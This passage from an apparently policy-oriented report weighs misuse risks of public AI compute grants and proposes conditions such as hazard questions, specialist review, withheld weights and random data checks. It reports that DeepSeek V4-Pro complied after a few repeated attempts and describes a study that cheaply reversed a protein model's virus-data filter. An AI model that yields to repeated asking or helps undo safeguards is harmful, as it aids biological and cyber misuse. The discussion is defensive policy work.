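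At these prices, a misuser has little reason to seek a grant to run a model. DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards were hardly an obstacle either, since the model only occasionally refused a task and complied after a few more attempts.

A grant would be more useful to someone who wanted to run a very large model without a hosting company seeing the requests. Renting 70 H100s for a month costs about $200,000. But a public supercomputer isn't private, because its staff log jobs and may monitor the network, which any attack on an outside system would have to pass through. At Discoverer, every user of the cluster can see how much computing each project uses. A public machine would therefore be better suited to preparing an attack offline, such as by looking for flaws in a copy of some software, than to carrying one out.

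### Defensive research on public compute

The protein-model study described earlier, which Maiwald and colleagues ran on Isambard-AI, shows what public compute can contribute to safety. By the usual formula, pretraining the study's 23 models would take about 21,000 H100-hours, or $83,000, not counting failed runs or later experiments. That is about a thousand times the compute needed to undo the filter on the largest model, which took at most 20 H100-hours.

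This supports the earlier claim that defensive research needs far more compute than misuse, at least in this case. The project would not have fitted within a Gateway grant, even with the top-up.

Maiwald and colleagues cut pretraining short because of their compute budget, so more compute would also have improved the study. Pretraining all 23 models for as many steps as the original ESM-2 models would have cost about $275,000 at the same rate, more than any Fast Lane grant.

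It is less certain that general grant programmes produce much research of this kind. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helped lead this study, so it is weak evidence of whether an outside group would have won the same amount of time. The NAIRR Pilot emphasised safe, secure and trustworthy AI in its first call for projects, while the UK's Gateway route lists resistance to adversarial attacks as one of many possible topics. Compute may not be the main shortage either. Voltage Park cites a survey in which 45% of organisations named limited resources or budgets as an obstacle to responsible AI measures, but 51% named gaps in knowledge and training. Voltage Park sells GPU time, so it has no obvious reason to play down the need for compute.

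Defensive studies can also help misusers. Maiwald and colleagues found that the filter takes little compute to reverse, and they acknowledge that this finding could be hazardous. They published it because it highlights the need for other safeguards, such as controls on access to models or data, but they withheld the models' weights, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code. A misuser who read the paper would learn that the filter can be reversed but would still have to do the work themselves.

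Their experiment taught models information about viruses that a filter had removed, and a cautious programme might want to prohibit such training. A blanket ban on hazardous fine-tuning would have stopped the experiment, and would also rule out most research on tamper resistance, which depends on trying to break safeguards.

### Possible conditions on grants

Conditions on a public compute allocation cannot stop someone from doing a $500 job on a rented machine. They are more useful for work that is too expensive to do on rented machines, and for honest projects that could produce something hazardous.

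The application form could ask whether the project will weaken a model's safeguards, train it to attack computer systems, or train it on data about viruses that infect people. Adding this question would take almost no work. Reviewers of UK Gateway applications currently score novelty, expected outputs and fit with policy, none of which concerns hazard. The question would flag projects whose researchers hadn't thought about the risk. Some applicants might lie, but a false answer would make it easier to revoke their access later.

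Projects that answer yes could then go to a specialist. Bristol already has a similar procedure for terrorist material. Researchers who need to handle it must get written permission from an ethics committee, and the university's information security staff and the director of the computing centre are then told. A similar rule for biological training would affect only a small share of projects. Three hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour would add $300 to a grant worth $20,000 or more. The delay might be a bigger problem, especially for programmes that promise access within days.

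The rule would have to cover more than the most dangerous pathogens, because data on related viruses can partly replace data on a missing one. Covering all viruses that infect people would prevent much of this substitution, but it would also cover a lot of ordinary vaccine research.

Restrictions on publishing weights could prevent more harm than either of these measures. If a grantee publishes a stripped or retrained model, later users don't have to make their own. Current rules tend to favour publication. Bristol's terms require users to share the useful results of their research with the public, and Discoverer requires non-commercial users to publish theirs. Projects can share results without releasing weights, as Maiwald and colleagues did. A programme could make this the default for projects that weaken safeguards or add hazardous knowledge, and let reviewers grant exceptions. Other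 scientists would find it harder to check the work, though a programme could give them supervised access to the weights on the same machine.

Hosted access goes further by letting grantees use a model without holding its weights. Heim and Anderljung proposed this for hazardous models in 2022, and the NAIRR pilot already offers credits for commercial models, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026). Hosting works well for an unreleased model, such as one a grantee trained on sensitive biological data. It achieves little for a model anyone can download, and it doesn't suit research that has to change the weights. It can also be expensive. Keeping a model the size of Kimi K3 available all year at 16-bit precision would take about 613,000 GPU-hours, worth $2.5 million.

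Inspecting data is the only one of these measures that might catch a grantee who lies. Checking every dataset would be slow and intrude on medical and commercial secrets, so random checks are more realistic. If staff inspected one project in 20, a dishonest grantee would face a 5% chance of inspection, and a skilled one might still hide the relevant files. But grantees work under their own names and risk their jobs, so even a small chance of discovery may deter some of them, though it would not affect people who rent compute instead.

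Programmes could also match the depth of review to the size of the grant. ACCESS, a separate US programme for research computing, already applies more scrutiny to larger requests. EuroHPC does the same in its largest category but asks only about technical feasibility for grants of up to $200,000. Sending every Fast Lane application to a panel would deprive start-ups of the quick decision that makes the scheme attractive. EuroHPC could instead reserve the panel for applicants who answer yes to the question about hazardous training and keep the four-day turnaround for everyone else.
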